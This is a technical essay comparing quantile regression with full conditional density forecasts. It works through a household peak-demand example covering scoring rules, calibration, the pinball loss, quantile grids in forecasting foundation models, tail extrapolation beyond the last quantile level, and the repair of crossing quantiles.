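# Quantile regression and full conditional densities in probabilistic forecasting: what a finite set of quantiles leaves out

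## Distributions, densities, quantiles and scores

Probabilistic forecasting means predicting how probable each possible value of a quantity is, instead of predicting a single value. Grid operators use it for electricity demand, meteorologists for wind and temperature, health agencies for the course of an epidemic, and banks for their losses. One widely used method is quantile regression, which the econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced in 1978. A quantile-regression model outputs a short list of values. For tomorrow's electricity demand, it might give the level that demand has a 10% chance of staying at or below, then the level for 20%, and so on up to 90%. Other methods output an entire distribution, as a formula with fitted parameters, a histogram, or a flexible curve whose shape a neural network controls.

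Developers have sometimes adopted quantile regression despite critics' view that a short list of quantiles leaves out too much. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) describe how the Chronos family of forecasting networks switched from sampled futures to quantiles in its later versions, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, and how the developers then reported better accuracy and much faster forecasts.

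### One distribution, three descriptions

A single number can be a poor forecast even when it is the correct average. In *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models*, Landsgesell, Knoll and Wenzel (2026) plot a data set whose outcomes form separate clusters for a given input. The mean falls between the clusters, typically far from any outcome.

A conditional predictive distribution is the set of probabilities that a forecast assigns to all possible values of an outcome Y, given the information x available at the time. It is called conditional because it depends on x. For example, in *Short-Term Density Forecasting of Low-Voltage Load using Bernstein-Polynomial Normalizing Flows*, Arpogaus, Voss and colleagues (2022) fed a network the last seven days of a household's electricity use, the time and a holiday marker, and obtained 48 distributions, one for each half-hour of the next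 day. The formulas below leave out x to keep them short.

Three functions describe such a distribution. The cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(y), is the probability that the outcome is at most y. The density, f(y), is the slope of the CDF at y. The quantile function, Q(τ), inverts the CDF. It takes a probability τ between 0 and 1 and returns the value that the outcome is at or below with that probability.

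Take a household whose peak demand tomorrow lies somewhere between 0 and 4 kilowatts (kW), and suppose the forecast on that range is

F(y) = y²/16.

Differentiating the CDF, F(y) = y²/16, gives the density, f(y) = y/8, and integrating the density from 0 to y recovers the CDF. Solving y²/16 = τ for y gives the quantile function, Q(τ) = 4√τ, so the median is Q(0.5) ≈ 2.83 kW. Solving 4√τ = y for τ returns the CDF.

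There is also a direct road from the quantile function to the density. Since F undoes Q, F(Q(τ)) = τ at every level. Differentiate both sides with respect to τ, and the chain rule gives f(Q(τ)) · Q′(τ) = 1. Writing y for Q(τ), so that τ = F(y), turns this into

f(y) = 1/Q′(F(y)).

In the example, Q′(τ) = 2/√τ. The CDF at 2 kW is 0.25, and the slope of the quantile function at that level is 4, so the density is 1/4, which agrees with y/8.

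| Peak demand y (kW) | CDF F(y) | Slope Q′(F(y)) | 1/Q′(F(y)) | Density y/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0625 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.5625 | 2.67 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

The density is low where a small step in τ moves the quantile a long way, and high where quantiles are close together. A density of 0.375 at 3 kW is a probability per kilowatt, not a probability, so the chance of a peak between 2.95 and 3.05 kW is 0.0375.

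Koenker, Leorato and Peracchi (2013), in *Distributional vs. Quantile Regression*, call the conditional CDF and the conditional quantile function equivalent characterizations of the distribution. When F is continuous and strictly increasing, each is the inverse of the other. Otherwise, Q(τ) is by convention the smallest y at which F(y) ≥ τ, and the two remain equivalent. An ordinary density, however, may not exist. If a rainfall forecast gives a 60% chance of no rain, the CDF jumps to 0.6 at zero and there is no ordinary density there, while the quantile function is flat at zero up to level 0.6.

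### What users ask of a forecast

Few users want a distribution for its own sake. The survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (Besher, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats point forecasts, intervals and quantiles as summaries that a user can draw from the distribution. The household example shows how to do this.

An 80% interval for the peak runs from Q(0.1) to Q(0.9), or from 1.26 to 3.79 kW. The chance of passing a fuse or tariff threshold of 3 kW is 1 − F(3), about 44%. The mean is the area under the quantile function between 0 and 1, which is 8/3, or 2.67 kW. Drawing a random number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computing Q(u) simulates a peak. For example, u = 0.64 gives 3.2 kW.

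A simulated path over several hours or days is harder to produce, because it depends on how the values at different times are related. High demand at six o'clock may make high demand at seven more likely, or less likely. Perez-Diaz and colleagues list six common forecasting tasks, five of which involve several time steps at once, such as forecasting the total over a week or the first time a machine's vibration exceeds its safety limit. They prove that separate distributions for each step are not enough for these tasks, because infinitely many joint distributions have the same distribution at each step. This applies to densities as much as to quantiles if the model forecasts each step separately.

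The CDF or the quantile function was enough for the single-step requests above, but some uses require the density at a point. *Ensemble-Based Peak Demand Probability Density Forecasting* (2025), a study of power-system scheduling, argues that gradient-based methods for finding the best schedule require a continuous density, and that a forecaster who has only quantiles must first smooth them into one. Forecasters most often need a density earlier, though, when they fit and score the model.

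### Scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number, S(F, y), to a forecast F and an outcome y. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat this number as a penalty, as does most recent work, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use the opposite sign, so scores from different papers may not be directly comparable.

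Not every penalty is safe to use, because some can tempt a forecaster to report something other than the distribution they believe in. Suppose the outcome really comes from a distribution G. A scoring rule is proper if

E[S(G, Y)] ≤ E[S(F, Y)] for every F, with Y drawn from G,

where E stands for the average over many draws. It is strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when F = G. Under a strictly proper rule, in other words, the true distribution is the unique best report on average.

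Two strictly proper rules matter most for the dispute over quantiles. The log score is

S(F, y) = −log f(y),

and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The indicator 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when x is at or above the outcome y and 0 otherwise. Plotted against x, it is a step at y, which is the CDF a forecaster would give if they knew the outcome in advance. The CRPS is the integral over x of the squared difference between this step and the forecast CDF.

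If the household's peak turns out to be 3 kW, the log score is −log 0.375, or 0.98 with natural logarithms. The CRPS for this forecast is 32/15 − y + y³/24, which is 0.26 kW at y = 3. A uniform forecast from 0 to 4 kW, with density 1/4, scores worse on both, with a log score of 1.39 and a CRPS of 0.58 kW. Had the peak been 2 kW, the two forecasts would have tied on the log score, and the uniform forecast would have had the better CRPS, 0.33 kW against 0.47 kW. A proper score guarantees only that no other forecast has a better expected score than the true distribution. If the true CDF is y²/16, the correct forecast averages 1.19 on the log score and 0.53 kW on the CRPS, against 1.39 and 0.67 kW for the uniform forecast.

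The log score depends only on the forecast density at the value that occurred, and it is infinite if that density was zero. The CRPS depends on the whole CDF, is measured in the units of the outcome, and does not require a density.

Scores can also be used to fit statistical models. Maximum likelihood, the standard fitting method, picks the parameters that give the observed outcomes the highest joint density. For independent observations, the joint density is a product of densities and its negative logarithm is a sum of log scores, so maximizing the likelihood is the same as minimizing the average log score. Gneiting and Raftery treat this as one case of a more general method. With enough data, the parameters that minimize the average penalty under any strictly proper scoring rule approach the true parameters, provided the model can represent the truth.

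With limited data or an imperfect model, the choice of scoring rule matters. Landsgesell and colleagues illustrate this with a family of scores that contains the CRPS. When a forecast puts all its probability on one value, each score is the absolute error raised to a power β. One toy model is off by 0.1 everywhere, while another is perfect except on a short stretch, where it is off by 2. The second model scores better at β = 0.2, and the first scores better at β = 1.073. Both scores are strictly proper, and neither ranking is wrong.

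### Calibration and sharpness

A score combines two distinct qualities, calibration and sharpness. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. On the days when a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance that demand will pass some threshold, demand should pass it about 30% of the time. Sharpness is how concentrated the predictive distribution is, so it depends only on the forecasts, while calibration also depends on the outcomes. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, proposed making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration, a working rule that most of the field has since adopted.

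The usual check on calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT), the value F(y) of the forecast CDF at the outcome. In the household example, a peak of 3 kW has a PIT of 0.5625. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad review of the field, calls a forecast calibrated if nobody could tell the observation from a random draw from the predictive distribution. The PIT values of calibrated forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so their histogram is flat.

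A flat histogram is weak evidence of a good forecast, however. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 days. For each day, they drew μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. An ideal forecaster knows μ and reports the second distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and reports the long-run distribution of outcomes every day, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 2. Both forecasters produce flat histograms. A third forecaster, who hands the task at random to one of three students, each biased in some way, produces a very nearly flat one.

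The first two forecasters differ in sharpness. The ideal forecaster's central 90% interval is 3.3 units wide, and the climatological forecaster's is 4.7. Proper scores reflect this difference. The expected log score is 1.42 for the ideal forecaster and 1.77 for the climatological one, and the expected CRPS is 0.56 and 0.80, respectively.

### Three complaints about quantile regression

Arpogaus and colleagues, whose paper proposes a rival method, put the case against quantile regression compactly. Restated as claims open to testing, their complaints are:

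1. The forecast is discrete. It approximates the distribution at a limited number of levels.
2. It has no density at arbitrary points.
3. It does not fit maximum-likelihood training.

Any fixed quantile grid, the finite list of levels at which a model outputs quantiles, is discrete, but the gaps between levels can be small. Arpogaus and colleagues gave their own quantile model 99 levels, from 0.01 to 0.99. The grid leaves out more at the ends. *Quantile Forecast Matching with a Bayesian Quantile Gaussian Process Model* (2025) points out that a set of quantiles carries no information about values below the lowest or above the highest, although disease-forecasting hubs require entrants to submit their forecasts in this form. With levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the household forecast gives a 10% chance of a peak above 3.79 kW but does not show how far above. *Ensemble-Based Peak Demand Probability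 Density Forecasting* makes the stronger claim that quantile methods cannot capture rare, costly events, because so few observations fall at extreme levels. But scarce data are a problem for every method. A parametric formula fills in the tail by assumption, and Perez-Diaz and colleagues warn that the wrong formula gives biased extreme quantiles.

Perez-Diaz and colleagues note that infinitely many densities agree with any finite set of quantiles. In the household example, the quantiles at levels 0.2 and 0.3 are 1.79 and 2.19 kW. A tenth of the probability lies between them, so the density averages about 0.25 per kilowatt there, but at exactly 2 kW it could take almost any value. Choosing a value requires an assumption, and the quality of the density then depends on that assumption as well as on the quantiles.

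A model without a density has no likelihood to maximize, so quantile regression minimizes the pinball loss instead, a tilted absolute error whose expected value is smallest at the chosen quantile. Arpogaus and colleagues call this loss ad hoc, which seems too strong, since maximum likelihood is itself one choice among many proper scores. Waghmare and Ziegel make the more useful point that minimizing a strictly proper score over whole distributions estimates every quantile at once, which classical quantile regression does not do. Training on a score does not guarantee the best result on that score. When Landsgesell and colleagues retrained a network called TabPFN under various scores, models trained on one score sometimes did worse on it than models trained on another.

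The three complaints are about finite grids and how models are trained, not about the quantile function itself. A quantile function known at every level carries the same information as the CDF, and as the density wherever a density exists. Arpogaus and colleagues add that sampling from a quantile model is not straightforward, but with a complete quantile function it takes one line of code. Other methods use finite grids too. Koenker and colleagues compare quantile regression with distributional regression, which estimates the CDF at a finite number of cutoffs and so also leaves gaps. Among recent networks for tabular data, TabPFN outputs a histogram and TabICLv2 a finite set of quantiles. A histogram also has a finite number of bins, but it comes with a rule for the density within each bin, commonly that it is constant. A list of quantiles alone has no such rule for the gaps between them.

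## How quantile regression forecasts, and what its grid leaves open

Ordinary regression fits the average outcome by minimizing squared errors. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, instead minimized a tilted absolute error, which makes the fitted line follow whichever quantile the analyst chooses. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces regression by absolute errors back to Boscovich and Laplace in the eighteenth century and to Edgeworth in 1888, but knows of nobody before the mid-1970s who was interested in fitting quantiles other than the median.

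### The pinball loss

For an outcome y, a forecast q and a level τ, the pinball loss is

ρ_τ(y − q) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At τ = 0.9, a forecast that is 1 kW too low has a loss of 0.9 and one that is 1 kW too high has a loss of 0.1, so minimizing the expected loss favors high forecasts. At τ = 0.5, both errors have the same loss, which is half the absolute error.

It remains to show that the best forecast is exactly the τ-quantile. If the outcome has CDF F and density f, the expected loss is

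L(q) = τ ∫_q^∞ (y − q) f(y) dy + (1 − τ) ∫_{−∞}^q (q − y) f(y) dy.

Raise q slightly. The loss falls at rate τ for outcomes above q, which have probability 1 − F(q), and rises at rate 1 − τ for outcomes below q, which have probability F(q). Outcomes at the boundary contribute nothing, because the loss there is zero. The slope of the expected loss is therefore

L′(q) = −τ(1 − F(q)) + (1 − τ)F(q) = F(q) − τ.

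This is negative when F(q) is below τ and positive when F(q) is above it, so the expected loss falls until q reaches the τ-quantile and then rises. If F equals τ over an interval, every point in that interval minimizes the expected loss.

For the household whose peak demand has the CDF y²/16 between 0 and 4 kW, the expected loss of a forecast q is τ(8/3 − q) + q³/48. At τ = 0.9, the expected loss is 0.33 for a forecast at the median, 2.83 kW, and 0.26 at 3 kW. It is lowest at the 0.9 quantile, 3.79 kW, where it is 0.12, and rises to 0.13 at 4 kW.

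In practice nobody knows F, so the analyst minimizes the average loss over past observations, and the fit balances counts instead of probabilities. For a linear model with p coefficients, including an intercept, Koenker shows that the number N of the n observations strictly below the fit satisfies N ≤ τn ≤ N + p, unless the data are specially aligned. With 1,000 observations, five coefficients and τ = 0.9, between 895 and 900 observations lie strictly below the fit.

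### One line per level, one output per level

The original model is linear in the predictors:

Q(τ | x) = β₀(τ) + β₁(τ)x₁ + … + β_k(τ)x_k.

Every coefficient depends on τ, so the analyst repeats the fit for each level of interest. *Quantile regression*, a tutorial from the Python library scikit-learn, does this for 100 simulated points with mean 10 + 0.5x and normal noise with standard deviation 0.5 + 0.5x. The true median line is 10 + 0.5x, the true 95% line is about 10.8 + 1.3x, and the true 5% line is about 9.2 − 0.3x. The central 90% interval therefore widens from 1.6 units at x = 0 to 18.1 at x = 10. Three separate fits capture this widening without a model of the variance, whereas least squares would have produced only the middle line.

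The tutorial's other data set has skewed noise with the same distribution at every x, so the true quantile lines are parallel. The fitted lines are not quite parallel. According to scikit-learn, more data or less extreme quantile levels would make the pattern clearer.

A neural network replaces the line with a more flexible function. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) forecast US unemployment one month ahead with a network that takes about 130 economic indicators and returns the quantile at one chosen level. They found that the flexibility helped only a little, while penalizing large coefficients was essential.

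Recent forecasting networks return all the levels at once. *Toto 2.0* (Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues, 2026) describes a time-series foundation model from the software-monitoring company Datadog. The model is trained on many series and applied to new ones without retraining. For each future time step it outputs nine numbers, one for each level from 0.1 to 0.9, and training minimizes the average of the nine pinball losses. The numbers may not come out in increasing order, so the model sorts them before returning a forecast. In the network described in *Time Flies When You Parallelise* (2026), the nine outputs are linear functions of one shared internal representation, so adding a level takes very little computation.

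Khwaja and colleagues call this design standard among leading models. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) lists Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, MOIRAI 2.0, TiRex and TimesFM among the models that use it.

### Why forecasters like it

The derivation did not require F to be normal, symmetric or single-peaked. A forecaster who assumes normal errors gets the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles wrong whenever the errors are skewed, even with unlimited data, while quantile regression needs only a good enough model of how each quantile depends on x. Dropping the normality assumption need not lose much efficiency. Bassett and Koenker proposed estimators built from regression quantiles that were about as efficient as least squares when the errors were normal and much more efficient for many other error distributions.

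Outliers have little effect on most quantiles. Suppose a faulty meter records one of 100 daily peaks as 390 kW instead of 3.9 kW. The sample mean rises by almost 3.9 kW, but the 0.9 quantile doesn't change, because that peak was already above it. Koenker calls quantiles local because probability can move around on either side of a quantile without changing it, as long as none crosses it. This robustness weakens toward the extremes, since the 95% quantile depends on roughly the largest 5% of the data, according to scikit-learn. It is also a drawback for a forecaster who wants to know how large rare outcomes get, because a true reading of 390 kW would leave the 0.9 quantile unchanged too.

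Quantiles can also be converted directly from one scale to another. If h is an increasing function, the τ-quantile of h(Y) is h applied to the τ-quantile of Y. For example, heat losses in a cable grow with the square of the load. The household's median peak is 2.83 kW, so the median of its squared peak is 2.83², or 8. Means cannot generally be converted this way. The mean peak is 2.67 kW, whose square is 7.1, but the mean of the squared peak is 8. A forecaster can therefore fit quantiles on a logarithmic scale, where the data may be easier to model, and convert them back without correction.

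Some decisions depend on a single quantile and nothing else. The standard case is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders z units before knowing the demand y. Each unit of unmet demand costs b, and each unsold unit costs h. Yuan and Wang (2026), in *Variable Selection for Feature-Based Newsvendor*, rewrite the cost as a multiple of the pinball loss:

b · max(y − z, 0) + h · max(z − y, 0) = (b + h) · ρ_τ(y − z), with τ = b/(b + h).

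The derivation above shows that the order with the lowest expected cost is the quantile at the shortage cost divided by the sum of the two costs. A newsagent who buys a paper for 1 euro and sells it for 3 loses 2 euros of profit on each missed sale and 1 euro on each unsold copy. The best order is therefore the quantile at 2/3, and the newsagent who places it sells out about one day in three.

The same rule applies to an electricity supplier that reserves capacity for the household's peak. The supplier pays 9 cents for each kilowatt it falls short and 1 cent for each kilowatt it does not use. The ratio is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so it should reserve the 0.9 quantile, 3.79 kW, at an expected cost of 1.2 cents. Reserving the mean, 2.67 kW, would have an expected cost of 4.0 cents. A full density would not improve the supplier's decision, and fitting the 0.9 quantile directly trains the model on the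 cost that the supplier pays.

A model that outputs only deciles serves the newsagent less well, because the 2/3 quantile the newsagent needs lies between the 0.6 and 0.7 quantiles. Using a nearby quantile often adds little to the expected loss, which is flat near its minimum. If the supplier's shortage cost rose to 19 cents, the right level would be 0.95, and staying at the 0.9 quantile would raise the expected cost by only about 4%. But this household's demand cannot exceed 4 kW, and the same shortcut can cost far more when very large outcomes are possible.

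### What the grid fixes

*Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models* (2026) points out that training on a set of quantile levels determines the forecast only at those levels. A model gives the median, for instance, only if its grid includes 0.5. All six quantile-trained models in that survey include it, but even a fairly fine grid can omit levels farther from the median. *Chronicle* (2026), which presents a joint model of text and time series, uses 21 levels evenly spaced from 0.05 to 0.95. The spacing is 0.045, so the grid includes neither 0.1 nor 0.9, and a user who wants a central 80% interval has to interpolate.

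Between two neighbouring levels, the CDF can take any increasing path. If a threshold y lies between the quantiles at levels τ₁ and τ₂, all that follows is

τ₁ ≤ F(y) ≤ τ₂.

The household's 0.8 and 0.9 quantiles are 3.58 and 3.79 kW, so the probability that the peak exceeds 3.7 kW is between 0.1 and 0.2. The nine deciles alone can't narrow this range, because the tenth of the probability between the two quantiles could lie entirely below 3.7 kW or entirely above it. The true probability is 0.144.

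When an event has two thresholds, uncertainty at both widens the range of possible probabilities. The deciles put the chance of a peak between 3 and 3.7 kW anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, and the true value is 0.29. For a threshold near the median, the difference between a probability of 0.4 and 0.5 may change nothing, but near the top of the grid, going from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the expected number of bad days and the fair price of insurance against them.

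These are worst cases, and for a smooth distribution a simple interpolation will usually come much closer. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (2023) examined decisions about dividing scarce medical resources. Rebuilding a full distribution from a forecaster's quantiles can change the best division, but the differences appeared relatively minor when the decision depended on the range the quantiles covered.

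The mean depends on the whole quantile function. For the household, the deciles show that the middle 80% of the probability contributes between 2.06 and 2.32 kW to the mean. The top tenth contributes at least 0.38 kW, but the deciles set no upper limit on its contribution. Moving one-thousandth of the probability from just above the 0.9 quantile to 10,000 kW would add about 10 kW to the mean and leave all nine quantiles unchanged. If demand cannot be negative and the connection cannot carry more than 4 kW, the mean must lie between 2.44 and 2.84 kW, but financial losses, river flows and epidemics seldom have such a limit.

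### Beyond the last level

Suppose that a company's monthly loss, in thousands of euros, has a 0.9 quantile of 100, and that the grid ends there. Two possible tails beyond 100 are

exponential: P(Y > y) = 0.1 · e^(−(y − 100)/20)

Pareto: P(Y > y) = 0.1 · (y/100)^(−5).

Both distributions give a 10% chance of a loss above 100. Their densities at 100 also agree, since 0.1/20 and 0.1 × 5/100 are both 0.005. Even a forecaster who knew the whole distribution up to 100, including its slope there, could not tell which of the two tails followed.

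| Quantity | Exponential tail | Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y > 150) | 0.0082 | 0.013 |
| P(Y > 200) | 0.00067 | 0.0031 |
| P(Y > 400) | 0.00000003 | 0.0001 |
| 0.99 quantile | 146 | 158 |
| 0.999 quantile | 192 | 251 |
| Mean of losses above 100 | 120 | 125 |
| Expected excess over 200 | 0.013 | 0.16 |

A loss above 400 has a probability of about 3 in 100 million under the exponential tail and about 1 in 10,000 under the Pareto tail, which makes it more than 3,000 times as likely under the Pareto tail. How much this matters depends on what the forecast is used for. The average loss in the worst tenth of months, which banks call the expected shortfall, differs by only 4% between the two tails, but the expected payout of an insurer that covers everything above 200 differs by a factor of almost 12.

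A more extreme tail, 0.1/(1 + (y − 100)/20), has the same 0.9 quantile and the same density at 100 as these two, but its mean is infinite. The deciles therefore do not determine even whether the expected loss is finite.

The disease-forecasting hubs collect only quantiles, so they have faced this problem in practice. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) illustrates what is missing by taking the quantiles of a log-normal distribution and adding either normal tails or Cauchy tails, which are so heavy that the mean does not exist. Both versions match the quantiles, so the log score cannot be computed from the quantiles alone, and the hubs' evaluators used a quantile-based score instead. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* warns that adding the wrong tails could cause severe errors in resource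 decisions that depend on the tail, for example if normal tails are attached to a forecast that was really log-normal.

Software has to return something when a user asks for a level outside the grid. *$t_0$* (2026) describes a forecasting model trained on deciles, whose released package returned the 0.9 quantile for any level above 0.9 and the 0.1 quantile for any level below 0.1. On GIFT-Eval, a widely used collection of forecasting data sets, outcomes fell at or below the supposed 0.99 quantile only 89.3% of the time, so they exceeded it about eleven times as often as they should have. The package for TiRex, another decile model, uses the same rule. Extending each tail through the two outermost quantiles roughly halved the pinball loss at levels 0.01 and 0.99, which suggests that even a crude assumption about the tail can be much better than none, at least at those levels.

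Perez-Diaz and colleagues say that extrapolating from deciles to the 1st or 99th percentile is unreliable without retraining. They also say that quantile forecasts are robust in the tails if the training levels cover the region of interest, so an obvious reply to the complaint is to train on more levels.

### More levels and fewer observations

Adding quantiles makes the forecast more precise between the outermost levels and requires only some extra outputs. With 99 evenly spaced levels, the number Arpogaus and colleagues gave their quantile model, the forecast probability of falling below any threshold between the outermost quantiles is confined to a range of one percentage point. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) still object in *Aurora-X* that predefined levels limit custom intervals and tail queries. The objection about custom intervals becomes much weaker as the grid becomes finer.

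For tail queries, the position of the outermost levels matters more than the total number of levels. Chronos-2 and the model in *Chronicle* both use 21 levels, but those of Chronos-2 extend from 0.01 to 0.99, while those of the *Chronicle* model extend only from 0.05 to 0.95. In the two-tail example, a 0.99 quantile would help distinguish the tails, since it is 146 under one and 158 under the other. It would still leave the probability of a loss above 400 anywhere between 0 and 0.01. Any finite grid leaves the shape of the distribution beyond its outermost levels undetermined in the same way.

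Moving the last level outward also makes it harder to learn. Among n observations, the expected number above the true τ-quantile is n(1 − τ). With 1,000 observations, that is 100 at level 0.9, ten at 0.99 and one at 0.999. In large samples of independent outcomes, the estimated quantile has a standard error of about

√(τ(1 − τ)/n) / f(Q(τ)).

The density in the denominator is small in the tail, so the standard error grows quickly there. With 1,000 losses from the example above, the standard error at level 0.9 is 1.9 under either tail. At 0.99 it is 6.3 under the exponential tail and 10 under the Pareto tail. The two 0.99 quantiles are only 12 apart, so a forecaster who added that level to tell the tails apart would often fail. With 100,000 losses, the standard errors would be ten times smaller and the forecaster could easily tell the tails apart.

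Pasche and Engelke (2022), in *Neural Networks for Extreme Quantile Regression*, simulated samples of 1,000 outcomes and estimated increasingly high quantiles by minimizing the pinball loss. The estimates were clearly biased above the 99.9% level, where the expected number of exceedances is less than one. Above that level, the loss is minimized by the largest observation, so the estimate stays the same as the level approaches 100%.

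Adding predictors further reduces the data available for each estimate. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) explain in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that estimating a conditional quantile at x requires enough observations near x that exceed the quantile. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) gives a rule of thumb for linear models. The usual normal approximation to the estimation error is adequate when there are at least 15 to 20 tail observations per predictor. With ten predictors at level 0.99, this means 15,000 to 20,000 observations in total. An indicator for rare days needs more. If holidays make up 2% of a sample of 20,000 days, about four of the 200 exceedances at level 0.99 fall on holidays, and the holiday coefficient depends on those four.

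Large pretrained networks have more tail data to learn from because they pool many series. The bigger versions of Toto 2.0 trained on 5 trillion data points, 1% of which is 50 billion. In the comparison of public models in *$t_0$*, Chronos-2's tail coverage stayed close to the stated probabilities. So the scarcity argument holds for one company's losses or one river, but it does not show that a network cannot learn the 0.99 level. The pooled observations help only if tails in other series resemble the tail of the series at hand. Good average coverage can also hide miscalibration because, as *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* notes, overconfidence in some cases can cancel underconfidence in others.

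Models that forecast by drawing samples also end up with few tail values. *$t_0$* describes the original Toto as drawing 256 values from its parametric output distribution and computing the quantiles from them. On average, fewer than three of those values lie above the 0.99 quantile.

Scarce tail data also make it harder to choose between finished forecasts. Suppose that two models put the 0.9999 quantile at 238 and 398, the true values under the exponential and Pareto tails, and that the largest loss in the test data is 200. Every outcome lies below both forecasts, so each forecast's penalty is (1 − τ)(q − y), and the lower forecast gets the smaller penalty whichever tail is correct. *Scoring Predictions at Extreme Quantiles* (2020) identifies this flaw and proposes a different score for such cases. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) generalizes the point in its subtitle, which equates the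 sample size with the number of exceedances. When the outcome lies below both forecasts, their penalties differ by (1 − τ) times the difference between the forecasts, whatever the outcome was, so even ten thousand days without an exceedance reveal little about which forecast is better.

To go beyond the data, a forecaster needs an assumption about the shape of the tail. Extreme value theory supplies one that holds approximately for most well-known distributions. Above a high threshold, the tail is close to a generalized Pareto distribution, which has a scale σ and a shape ξ. If the threshold is the quantile at level τ₀, then for higher levels

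Q(τ) ≈ Q(τ₀) + (σ/ξ) · [((1 − τ₀)/(1 − τ))^ξ − 1].

Both tails in the example belong to this family, with τ₀ = 0.9 and σ = 20. The Pareto tail has ξ = 0.2, and the exponential tail is the limit as ξ goes to 0. The difference between 3 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000 comes entirely from ξ, which the forecaster must estimate from the observations above the threshold.

Pasche and Engelke combined the two approaches to forecast floods on the river Aare in Bern. They used quantile regression for the threshold, where data were plentiful, and a neural network fitted by maximum likelihood for σ and ξ, both of which could vary with recent rainfall and upstream flow. They trained the model on data from 1930 to 1958 and applied it to the flood of August 2005. The day before the river first passed its 100-year level, the model's forecast probability of that event was about 2.5%, or 920 times its long-run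 value. For daily data, the 100-year level is the quantile at 1 − 1/36,500. On average, 29 years of records contain only 0.3 days above it, so no quantile level in a grid, fitted to those records, could have produced the forecast without the assumed tail.

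## Turning a set of quantiles into a density

The Aare flood forecast needed an assumption about the shape of the tail. A forecaster who wants a density at every point must also make assumptions about the gaps between quantiles. *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) describes software that fills the gaps and adds the tails automatically. The model is a neural network that takes a table of known cases and a new row whose outcome is missing, and predicts that outcome without further training. It outputs 999 quantiles, at levels 0.001, 0.002, …, 0.999. The software sorts them into increasing order, joins neighbours with straight lines and attaches an exponential tail at each end.

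### Quantiles in the wrong order

A quantile function cannot decrease, because the value that demand stays below with probability 0.8 is at least as high as the value for 0.7. Quantile regression usually fits each quantile separately, so the fitted values can come out in the wrong order, a problem known as quantile crossing.

Chernozhukov, Fernández-Val and Galichon (2007), in *Quantile and Probability Curves Without Crossing*, give two causes of crossing. Sampling error can swap two estimates whose true values are close, and a model of the wrong form can produce crossing however much data there is. In scikit-learn's example, the true 5% and 95% lines, about 9.2 − 0.3x and 10.8 + 1.3x, meet at x = −1. All the data lie to the right of that point, but extending the lines to x = −2 would give a 5% quantile of 9.8 and a 95% quantile of 8.2. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend a more flexible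 model in such cases, and treat crossing that sampling error cannot explain as a clear sign that the model is misspecified.

An analyst can also add constraints during the fit to prevent quantiles from crossing. According to *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* (2021), such constraints may improve accuracy, but they slow the fit and guarantee the right order only at the predictor values where the analyst imposes them. Repairing the order after the fit takes almost no computation and works at every predictor value.

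The simplest repair is to sort the values. Suppose a model of the household's peak demand outputs 3.6 kW at level 0.7 and 3.3 kW at level 0.8, when the true quantiles are 3.35 and 3.58 kW. Sorting swaps the two values, which brings both within 0.05 kW of the truth. The main alternative is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the original values in squared distance. Here it replaces both values with their average, 3.45 kW.

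*Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression* contains a proof that neither repair can increase the total pinball loss, whatever the outcome. For sorting, the reason becomes clear if the loss is in the form

ρ_τ(y − q) = τ(y − q) + max(q − y, 0).

Swapping two forecasts changes the sum of the −τq terms but not the sum of the maximum terms. In the example, the total loss falls by (0.8 − 0.7) × (3.6 − 3.3) = 0.03, whether the peak is 1 kW or 4 kW. A longer list can be sorted by a series of such swaps.

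Chernozhukov and colleagues arrived at sorting by way of simulation. Take a fitted curve Q̂(u) that falls in places, draw u uniformly between 0 and 1, and record Q̂(u). The recorded values have a valid CDF even though Q̂ is not a valid quantile function:

F̂(y) = ∫₀¹ 1{Q̂(u) ≤ y} du.

The inverse of F̂ is a proper quantile function, called the rearrangement of Q̂. It can be computed by sorting the values of Q̂ on a fine, evenly spaced grid. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the rearranged curve is never further from the true quantile function than the original was, as measured by average absolute error, root mean squared error or largest error. This holds for any sample size and any estimation method. However, a forecast can still be far too narrow after its quantiles are put in order.

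They also compared the two repairs in a simulation based on the earnings of American men who were of draft age during the Vietnam War. The choice of repair made little difference to the accuracy of the quantiles themselves. For veterans, rearrangement reduced the largest error in the estimated quantile function by 14% on average, and isotonic regression by 13%. The average absolute error fell by only 3% and 2%, respectively.

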